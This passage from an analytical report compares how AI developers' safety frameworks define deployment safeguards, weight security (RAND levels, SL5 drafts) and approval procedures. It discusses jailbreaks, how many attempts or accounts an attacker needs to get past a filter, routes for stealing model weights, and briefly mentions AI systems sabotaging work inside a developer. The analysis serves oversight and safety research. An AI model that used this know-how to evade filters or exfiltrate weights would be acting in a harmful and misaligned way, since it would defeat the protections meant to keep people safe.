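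Since one claim is enough for each route, two engineers could follow the text and build systems with almost nothing in common. One might open the model to the public, train it to refuse dangerous questions and pay red-teamers to attack it. The other might skip refusals and give the model only to a few hundred biologists whose identity and employer OpenAI had checked. Both designs could be safe. The flexibility is deliberate and sensible, because a model for vetted scientists would be useless if it refused every question about pathogens. But the High standard doesn't set a specific level of protection that both designs must meet, except that each must "sufficiently" reduce the risk.

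OpenAI's example tests come close to setting a threshold. "Time to patching a new known jailbreak" and the number of accounts a red-teamer can open without detection are both good measures, but OpenAI doesn't specify what values they must reach.

When OpenAI selects safeguards for a deployment, it commits to identifying a method for measuring each one's efficacy and "an efficacy threshold". This is probably the framework's most useful sentence on deployment safeguards. An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could list the safeguards for a particular model and check whether each has a threshold, whether OpenAI set it before running the test, and whether the safeguard passed. The public can't do this from the framework, which doesn't give the threshold values. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards on any model past the High capability threshold, but it may redact or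 summarise it to protect safety or intellectual property.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* correctly objects that the framework's published safeguard sections generally don't state any level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That conclusion goes slightly too far, because the framework requires OpenAI to set and test a threshold for each safeguard. This rules out releasing a model with a few untested filters, though OpenAI could still set the thresholds low.

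OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The last condition sets a minimum that an outsider could try to check, but that minimum would be very low if the competitor had no safeguards.

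OpenAI's practice is much more specific than its framework. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's protections against hackers misusing Astra, a new model. The company combined refusal training with classifiers and later detection of abuse, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and initially gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

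These safeguards fit the framework's examples well, but its wording determines little about how effective safeguards must be. OpenAI launched both models under the April 2025 text, which doesn't indicate whether 59% or 91.5% is enough. Since classifiers run behind the refusals, the overall share of attacks that succeed should be lower than either figure suggests, but the framework sets no threshold for that share either.

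OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document added in May 2026, covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations". The document sorts models into risk tiers, with a description and examples for each, but doesn't assign safeguards to the tiers. It mentions classifiers, human review and investigations as ways for OpenAI to find out after a launch whether it needs further safeguards. An engineer would learn less from it than from the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of that older framework.

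### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The other large developers mostly set outcome requirements too. Amazon's "appropriately mitigate" and Microsoft's "effectively reduce", like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", do not specify how much protection is required.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gave examples of safeguards the company might use, including refusal training, monitoring, user verification and bug bounties. Whichever it chose, the company had to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An internal governance body then had to find the safety case adequate before general release. An engineer reading the framework would know that someone will examine the evidence, and roughly what form it should take, but not what would persuade them. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the company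 wouldn't release a model in its High risk tier until mitigations had brought the risk down to Moderate. This requirement is only as clear as the boundary between the two tiers. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

xAI's framework of August 2025 is the exception, because it had a number. To deploy a system, xAI required it to answer fewer than one in twenty "restricted" queries. Given the list of queries and the rules for marking answers, two outsiders would very likely agree on whether a model had passed, which is more than they could do with any of the other texts.

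It's unclear how much passing xAI's test would show. If a model answers just under 5% of restricted queries and each rewording of a question counts as an independent attempt, someone who tries twenty rewordings has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a clever attacker would do better than a random one. The result also depends heavily on whether the test set contains jailbreaks or only plain questions. xAI has since revised its framework.

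The 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese developer, sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. Models in the yellow zone required controlled deployment and stronger mitigations, but the word "stronger" does not specify how much. Models in the red zone required a halt to development or deployment.

The table compares the main texts with the six elements. Where a cell has quotation marks, the meaning of the requirement depends mostly on the developer's quoted word.

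| Text | What it covers | Attacker | Measure or result | Evidence | Judge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard, 2024–26 | Models past the weapons threshold | Non-state actors with "realistic" resources | Dangerous help "highly unlikely" to be consistent | Red-teaming with no pass mark | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Before deployment, then yearly |
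| Anthropic, Roadmap goal, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons classifiers | Bug bounty participants, as a benchmark | An attack method at least as good as theirs | Comparative report | Anthropic | 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI, High standard, 2025 | Every plausible known route to severe harm | Malicious users; novices for biology | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | A test and threshold for each safeguard | OpenAI's leadership, after internal advice | Before external deployment |
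| OpenAI, governance framework, 2026 | Models that the laws cover | Varies with the risk tier | "Acceptable" remaining risk | Written justification | OpenAI | Before deployment |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Models past a capability threshold | Left to threat modelling | Safeguards "adequate" | Safety case | Internal governance body | Before general release |
| Meta, 2025 | Models in the High risk tier | Left to threat scenarios | Risk reduced to Moderate | Meta's assessment | Meta | Before release |
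| xAI, 2025 | "Restricted" queries | Depends on the test set | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | Test results | xAI | Before deployment |
| Microsoft | Models with dangerous capabilities | Left to Microsoft's assessment | Harm "effectively" reduced | Microsoft's assessment | Microsoft | Before deployment |
| Amazon, 2025 | Models past a capability threshold | Malicious actors | Risk "appropriately" mitigated | Amazon's assessment | Amazon | Before deployment |

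The frameworks in the table are clearest about when safeguards must be in place. Almost every developer ties them to a model's release, which outsiders can usually observe. The frameworks are least clear about the measure or result they require, which is what an engineer most needs to know. Every judge listed is either the developer or someone who works for it.

### What an engineer would still have to ask

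When a model reaches the High threshold for biology, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to list the ways a novice could use it to make a known biological weapon, pick at least one safeguard for each, choose a test and a threshold for every safeguard, and report all of this before the external launch. The framework doesn't specify whether the launch needs a classifier, and a sufficiently strict list of approved customers might be enough instead.

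Anthropic's old ASL-3 standard was more specific. It required several different layers of safeguards, a red-teaming programme, a way to find and patch jailbreaks, and logs good enough to support all of these. It also gave engineers reason to advise against releasing the model's weights. An engineer could have listed the components from the text alone, but could not have written a specification for any of them.

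The safeguard requirements would leave engineers with much the same questions. They would need to know how many hours of attack a model must withstand, how skilled the attackers would be, and whether the model fails if it gives them one useful answer or only if it gives them a complete recipe. They would also need to know how long a known jailbreak can remain unfixed before the company must switch the model off, and whether a university email address is enough to make someone a trusted user or somebody has to phone the laboratory.

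An engineer would also need to know how many legitimate users the safeguards are allowed to block. A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the engineer has to choose the cut-off at which it intervenes. A lower cut-off catches more would-be attackers but also blocks more students, vaccine researchers and doctors. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction for legitimate users at launch than it ultimately wanted. The engineer could build the classifier without a limit on missed attacks or false alarms, but wouldn't know from the text which cut-off to choose.

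## What security safeguards do they require, and what do outside benchmarks add?

Developers can cite outside standards for the security of model weights, unlike for deployment safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to a scale from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, and some frameworks also cite security standards that ordinary software companies use. These references make a promise clearer only if the developer specifies which part of the document it is adopting and commits to meeting it.

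### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies. They then drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures that a company would probably need at a minimum. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it.

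| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through an interface that makes copying hard, approval by several people, attacks by an elite outside team |
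| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no outside devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

RAND based the measures on an analysis of 38 ways to steal the weights, grouped into nine categories and ranging from cracking passwords and bribing employees to seizing the site by military force. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection. If an attack scored above 1 for a class of attacker, the matching security level had to include a defence against it.

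The hardware limit at SL4 can work even against someone who has already broken in. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes. If they take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte per second leave the network, a thief who controlled every computer inside would still need about 23 days to get a full copy out, which gives the company time to notice. The limit barely affects ordinary use, because the text a model writes takes up very little space.

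The top two levels rest on weaker evidence than the others, because the experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals can. RAND also warns against measuring a state attacker by the cost of an attack. An intelligence service that has already spent $500,000 building a hacking tool can reuse it for far less. A requirement that defines the attacker by budget, such as ten people with $1 million, therefore describes criminals better than it describes intelligence services.

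A developer that cites "SL3" could mean either the definition of SL3, which requires an outcome (the system "can likely thwart" crime syndicates and insiders), or the SL3 benchmark, which is a list of measures. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and some items would be hard to audit. For example, the attacks by an outside team must have "substantial funding", but the benchmark's summary gives no figure. Citing the level makes it much clearer which attackers the developer has in mind, but the developer still has to specify what evidence would show that it has reached the level and who would judge.

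### From a scale to a standard

In 2026, several groups were working to turn the levels into something closer to a standard. The most detailed draft is for SL5. More than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders, are working with the group developing it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

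The group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls (individual security requirements) in 10 families. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay selects controls from the catalogue, adapts them to a particular kind of system and adds new ones where necessary. An auditor can check these controls one by one, which isn't possible with a phrase like "nation-state security".

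The first version of the standard concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce, which a company has to plan years ahead to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company could probably meet all 43 controls and still fall short of SL5.

Work on SL3 is also under way. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by a RAND researcher on a "RAND SL3 Standard". Another talk, by a speaker from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre for testing AI, is on a security standard framework for AI data centres. SL4 seems to have no comparable draft, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention that level for some of their most dangerous capability thresholds.

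The same month, Guo and Tomlinson published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first public draft of NIST guidance. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the draft analyses threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations. This is useful groundwork, but not a test that a developer can pass or fail.

SL5 may also be achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility for running trained models and argues that companies can build one today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, links that physically let data flow in only one direction. RAND recommends such facilities for national security and emergency response. But a developer would also have to protect the weights during training and research, when its staff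 need to work with them much more freely.

None of this obliges a developer to choose a particular level. RAND's companion report on protecting research secrets, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". RAND describes the protection a company would need against a given attacker, but the company's own framework has to specify which attacker it will stop, and when.

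### Google DeepMind recommends a level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, assigns a security level to every critical capability level, its term for a capability threshold:

- Security level 2+ for serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for serious help with cyberattacks, and for large-scale manipulation
- Security level 3 for a model that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate
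- Security level 4 for a model that can fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities, at a similar cost

Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each security level but explicitly leaves out the benchmarks. This is defensible, since RAND presents the benchmarks only as information for security teams. But it means that "security level 4" in the company's framework doesn't require hardware limits on outgoing data or any other specific measure. A footnote lists some measures that the level "may include", such as isolating the weights and strengthening data centre security.

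Google DeepMind also only recommends the levels. A model that reaches a threshold is acceptable if its security meets the recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". The company says it may make that assessment if, for example, its security matches what others apply to similar models. Suppose a Google model reaches the threshold for level 3, but Google and a competitor with an equally capable model both apply level 2+ security. Google DeepMind could judge its security adequate and continue without breaking its framework. It could also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

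The company justifies this by arguing that high security at one developer has limited value if thieves can take an equally dangerous model from another. That is a good reason to want common standards but a weaker one for leaving the requirement open, because the developer judges which models are similar and how well their owners protect them, and companies rarely publish the details of their security. Google DeepMind (2025) already described the levels as recommendations for the whole field in February 2025, so this isn't a recent retreat.

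Google DeepMind created level 2+ to add measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. The added measures may include background checks, a dedicated insider risk team and round-the-clock incident response. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the change but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement. The new level is also hard to distinguish from SL3, which RAND defined as protection against crime syndicates and insiders. An outsider can't tell how much of SL3 a developer at level 2+ could leave out.

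Google DeepMind's reason for choosing 2+ for weapons is that the people who would gain most from the model's help have few resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is unconvincing because a capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and then people with few resources would have them too. Google DeepMind mentions leaks in the same passage as a reason why losing the weights could be highly damaging.

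### What SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST documents cover

Anthropic's policy from 2024 to early 2026 also cited several general security standards, and the company's plans mentioned ISO 27001. They differ in what they cover and in who checks:

- SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the professional body for US accountants. A Type I report covers how the company has designed its controls on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.
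- ISO 27001 requires the company to assess its own risks, select controls to deal with them and keep both under review, and an outside body certifies that it does so. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. ISO 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI systems.
- NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and optional additions, written mainly for US government systems. Many of them contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it must review access. NIST doesn't certify companies against it.
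- NIST SP 800-171 is a shorter list for contractors that hold sensitive government information. RAND includes it in the SL3 benchmark, as one item among dozens.

Outsiders can't use standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 to judge whether a company's model weights would survive an attack by a state. Auditors check whether the company has suitable controls for the risks it has identified and whether it operates them. If its risk assessment doesn't include a foreign intelligence service, the company can pass without any defence against one. RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved from fixed security levels to letting each organisation define its own needs, so organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what they need.

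Strict security requirements don't reliably keep state attackers out either. RAND points out that foreign agencies can penetrate many kinds of US critical infrastructure despite those industries' security rules, and that Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches.

Anthropic cited SOC 2 compliance as outside evidence for ASL-2, which is the level below ASL-3 and was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. That seems about right, because a certificate is decent evidence that a company does the basics. A certificate also comes from an outside judge who signs a dated document, which RAND's levels lack, but it doesn't specify the attacker as RAND's levels do, and a checkable promise needs both.

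### Incorporation by reference

A document can make another document's requirements part of its own, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A developer that does this has to decide which edition of the other document applies, how much of it to adopt, and who certifies compliance.

When a US federal agency writes an outside standard into a regulation, it adopts a specific edition, and later revisions don't apply until the agency approves them. Readers can look up exactly what the rule requires, but the edition may become outdated. Adopting whatever edition is current avoids that problem but lets the standard's publisher raise or lower a developer's obligations. The changes between editions can be large, as when the 2022 edition of ISO 27001 reorganised the 2013 edition's 114 controls into 93. Anthropic's policy named "NIST 800-53" without an edition, although the link led to revision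 5.

The verb a company uses to commit to a standard matters even more than the edition it cites. A company that "complies with" a standard has to meet all of it, but one that "aligns with" it can leave parts out. Anthropic promised to "align to and, as needed, extend" industry-standard security frameworks, and to align "where appropriate" with existing guidance. Its examples were RAND's report, joint advice from government security agencies, ISO 42001, SOC 2, two NIST documents and two industry initiatives. The initiatives are groups of companies and experts that publish many things, so it is unclear what aligning with them would involve. RAND's report covers everything from protection against hobbyists to protection against the most capable states, and Anthropic didn't specify a level. Readers therefore can't tell from these sources which controls the company had to have.

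An accounting firm could have confirmed that Anthropic had a SOC 2 report, but no recognised body certifies alignment with RAND's levels. A developer could fill this gap by promising, for example, that before each deployment an outside auditor will publicly confirm that every system holding the weights meets all the SL3 measures in the 2024 RAND benchmark. The auditor would still have to interpret a few words, such as "elite", but would know which measures to check.

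### Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard was unusually clear about which attackers it covered. It required the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The attackers it listed were hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

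This is close to RAND's SL3. An outsider would know that if an ordinary criminal gang stole the weights, the theft would at least be strong evidence that Anthropic had broken its promise. A theft by Chinese or Russian intelligence in an operation aimed at the company wouldn't by itself show that.

The standard was much less clear about what Anthropic had to do. It set four criteria:

1. Map the threats to the weights, following good practice, and plan how to revise the map.
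2. Align with security frameworks. This covered access controls, the security of software and hardware suppliers, monitoring, and staffing. Anthropic expected to need about 5–10% of its employees in security or related work.
3. Develop plans to audit the security programme and report the findings to management. Anthropic expected these to include independent testing by "industry-renowned" experts.
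4. Document how models would meet the other criteria on a partner's systems.

The staffing figure is the only measure with a number, and an auditor could check it from a staff list. But it measures effort, and Anthropic only "expected" to need it. The audit criterion required plans for audits, so it didn't strictly require a successful audit before deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the standard, as they did for deployment.

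When Anthropic introduced this standard in October 2024, it said it had deliberately made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". The binding text specified the outcome only as "highly protected". Anthropic put more detail in a non-binding plan, which it kept general to avoid helping attackers. Under the plan, employees would get privileged access to the weights only temporarily, and would need a hardware login key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. The company would also sweep its offices for listening devices and plant fake weights to catch intruders.

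If Anthropic missed the standard, it had to use equivalent interim protection, such as keeping the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. If that protection failed, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training any new model once that model became as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security.

### The change in May 2025

Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025 by rewriting a footnote about insiders. Until then, it had promised to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, it promised controls only against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which now meant anyone who had permanent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

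Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun work on the protections earlier because it expected its next models might need them.

The new definition of a sophisticated insider depends mainly on access, not skill. It covers a junior engineer who can request two hours on a training server, but not a highly skilled hacker in the sales department, who counts as a basic insider. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to replace permanent access with temporary access on request. If it did, its commitment would exclude everyone who worked directly with the weights.

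Critics raised three main complaints. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could get this kind of access, so the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own engineers from stealing the weights may not be able to stop criminals either. And the timing suggested that Anthropic might have been unable to meet the requirement as it was worded earlier.

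The complaint about stolen accounts seems the strongest. RAND likewise says that measures against insiders reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them. After the change, organised cybercrime was still in scope, but the footnote doesn't settle whether a gang that uses an engineer's stolen login counts as a criminal group or as a sophisticated insider. The natural reading is that Anthropic still had to stop the gang, which would require much of the protection against insiders that it had just excluded.

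Public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic had fallen short of the earlier wording. The company might have met it with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or it might have concluded that the earlier wording required more than the risk justified.

Anthropic described the change as "a minor revision" and justified it separately for each of the two capability thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, its main concern was that many people might get access to a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely through a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, than through theft, and it thought the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. For models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, it expected the danger to come mostly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require stealing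 the weights.

The argument about weapons is plausible, though it depends on two probabilities that Anthropic didn't estimate publicly. A universal jailbreak may be more likely than theft by an employee, but Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, and it can't recall published weights. The argument about AI research is harder to accept. The policy required the ASL-3 Security Standard at that threshold, and the test for the standard was how well Anthropic protected its weights from theft. If theft hardly matters there, it's unclear why the policy required the standard. Other analysts include these insiders in the threat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) names both capable states and sophisticated insiders as threats to the data centres that train frontier models.

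Although the rewritten footnote weakens Anthropic's promise, it is more precise in one respect and makes the promise easier to check. Auditors could disagree about whether an employee is "highly sophisticated", but they could check who has access to certain systems by reading the permission lists, if Anthropic told them which systems count.

### What the developers promise now

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. These include "a number of noteworthy security controls", which the policy doesn't list. The controls may change as long as the protection stays at least as robust. This sets a minimum, but an outsider would have to know how good the security was to begin with to check it.

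The policy mentions RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. It doesn't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. When it introduced this approach in February 2026, Anthropic said that one company would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve some of the protection against state-level actors that it had once envisaged. For automated AI research, its own plan includes ambitious security research projects and central logs of all critical development work. An outsider could check whether the projects and logs exist, but they don't guarantee any particular level of security.

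The table compares the main developers' wording. The entries for Meta, Microsoft and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks, which they have since revised.

| Developer | Attackers or outside level named | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | RAND SL4, but only as advice to the industry | To "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | The goals of RAND's levels, from 2+ to 4 | The recommended level, or security it "otherwise" finds adequate |
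| OpenAI, 2025 | Left to its own threat modelling | A list of practices it "will require", including layered defences and outside audits |
| Amazon, 2025 | Malicious actors | Measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Security that increases with the model's risk |
| Meta, 2025 | None | Restricted access and protection against hacking, limited at the highest tier to what is feasible and commercially practical |
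| xAI, 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | Security standards sufficient to prevent theft |

Microsoft and xAI were clearer than most about which attackers they meant to stop, and the European Union's code of practice now requires its signatories to specify this too. OpenAI was clearer about what it would do. None of these texts sets out a test of whether the safeguards would stop the named attackers, and developers don't publish results that would show this either. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force could only estimate which RAND level the leading AI companies had reached, because none of them had made it public.

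## How is it decided that safeguards are good enough?

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to go ahead. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed procedure for making this decision. It specifies who decides and what they read first, but not how much protection is enough.

### OpenAI's procedure

The Preparedness Framework sets out four steps:

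1. Staff compile a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and matches each one to safeguards. It also covers how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any notable limitations in the information.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company, reviews the report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release.
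3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports. The board can reverse a decision.

The SAG only advises OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. In OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so a negative finding doesn't stop a launch by itself. OpenAI does document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

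One judgement can also cover many launches. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, and its framework applies to a new deployment only if it might reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. This avoids repeating work, but OpenAI may launch a later model based on tests it ran before the latest jailbreaks were known. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected.

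In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines with stronger checks for a different decision, whether to start or continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond. Each of the senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run.

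OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. They allow a head of safety who finds the evidence insufficient to stop a training run, whereas the deployment procedure gives the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) no such power over a release.

### What "sufficiently minimize" means

The SAG has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Minimizing a risk means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" lets OpenAI stop short of that, and the framework doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

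OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current framework, promised "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize'" risks. The requirements improved mostly in the evidence they call for. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI reran its capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, and could deploy the model only if it scored "medium" or lower. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed, which seems right, because a model that refuses dangerous questions will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if a jailbreak could still extract that knowledge. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to test each safeguard against a threshold that OpenAI chooses. This is a better way to learn whether safeguards work, but there is no longer a published pass mark.

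The SAG bases its finding on the model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The last factor makes "sufficiently" harder to define, because the framework doesn't explain how much competitors' models can affect a finding in an ordinary review before OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering its required safeguards.

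OpenAI's compliance document instead uses the word "acceptable" and requires "appropriate safety margins". It gives one example of such a margin, which is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out. That is a cautious way to decide when safeguards are due, but it doesn't make them stronger. A more useful provision requires OpenAI to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. For example, if the reasoning assumed that nobody had a working universal jailbreak and someone later published one, an auditor could check whether OpenAI had reconsidered.

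Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used similar tests. For misuse, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. For models that might pursue goals of their own, Anthropic planned to write a case explaining "how we have mitigated these risks to acceptable levels", according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 policies. For weapons risks, Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. This compares new safeguards with old ones without defining how much is enough, so it works only if the old ones were good enough.

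Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a governance body to find the safety case "adequate". It named three councils that might review the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold, a warning level set for its tests. But the sentence naming them used "such as" and "and/or", which left unclear which councils had to approve the response.

### Ways to define "sufficient"

A developer could define "sufficient" with a list of safeguards to implement, a test with a pass mark, or an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

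If a framework lists the safeguards it requires, they count as sufficient once every item is in place. The list might include a classifier on every conversation, identity checks for everyone who wants advanced help with biology, and investigators on duty day and night. An auditor could check these quickly. But someone has to work out beforehand that the items are enough, and they may stop being enough as models improve. OpenAI's required security practices are a bit like such a list, though many are loosely worded.

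A pass mark sets the result that safeguards must achieve and lets the developer choose the design. xAI's limit of one answer in twenty restricted queries applied to the whole system. OpenAI's efficacy thresholds apply to individual safeguards, which is a weaker guarantee because a refusal-trained model and a classifier might each pass its own test and still fail against the same jailbreak. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers test safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests make it easier to find the weak component, and combined tests better show what a real attacker would face.

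An argued case is usually called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as an argument that has to be defensible and that applies to a particular setting. For a model that knows a lot about biology, the argument might run as follows:

- We have found every serious route from the model to a biological attack.
- On each route, an attacker would need the model's help with at least one difficult step.
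- Getting that help takes about 40 hours of skilled work, because of our safeguards.
- Few attackers would persist that long, and we would catch most of those who did.
- The remaining risk is therefore acceptable.

Each claim has its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge whichever looks weakest. A safety case can also include evidence that is hard to score, such as interviews with weapons experts. But two reviewers could agree on the first four claims and disagree about the last. To settle that disagreement, the developer would have to state how much risk it accepts, which the frameworks don't do.

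### The attacker's budget

A pass mark can also leave out something essential, such as how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to get dangerous help, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. An attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is only about 10%.

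An attacker can open more accounts, though:

| Accounts, each closed after 10 attempts | Total attempts | Chance of getting through at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 7 | 70 | 51% |
| 30 | 300 | 95% |

The filter is the same in every row. Whether it counts as "robust" depends on how many attempts the attacker can make, so a framework that promises robustness without specifying that number doesn't determine whether the filter is good enough. The developer could improve the filter, but to keep someone with 300 attempts below a 10% chance of success, the filter would have to let through only about one attempt in 2,850. Or the developer could keep the 99% filter and make new accounts hard to get, which might be much cheaper.

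OpenAI's framework suggests measuring red-teaming by "success per resources", and it applies the same measure to testers who try to open accounts without detection. But it doesn't give a figure for the resources, such as 100 hours of expert time or $50,000, or set a maximum success rate.

The developer also has to decide how sure it wants to be that the filter stops 99% of attempts, which is part of what people mean by a "level of assurance". To be 95% confident that the filter lets through less than 1%, the developer would need about 300 independent tests in a row without a failure, because a filter that let through exactly 1% would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 2,850, it would need about 8,500. A claim that a filter "stops 99% of attacks" could be based on fifty tests or fifty thousand, and the larger number would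 justify much more trust.

Real attackers make the calculation less reliable because they learn from their failures and share what works. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that in fields like cybersecurity, covering 99% of the ways in can mean stopping 1% of attacks. This is because attackers look for the gap and then all use it. A single universal jailbreak would make the next 299 attempts unnecessary. The hours that skilled testers need to find a working jailbreak are therefore often more informative than the percentage of prompts that a filter blocks.

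### Attempts to measure safeguard strength

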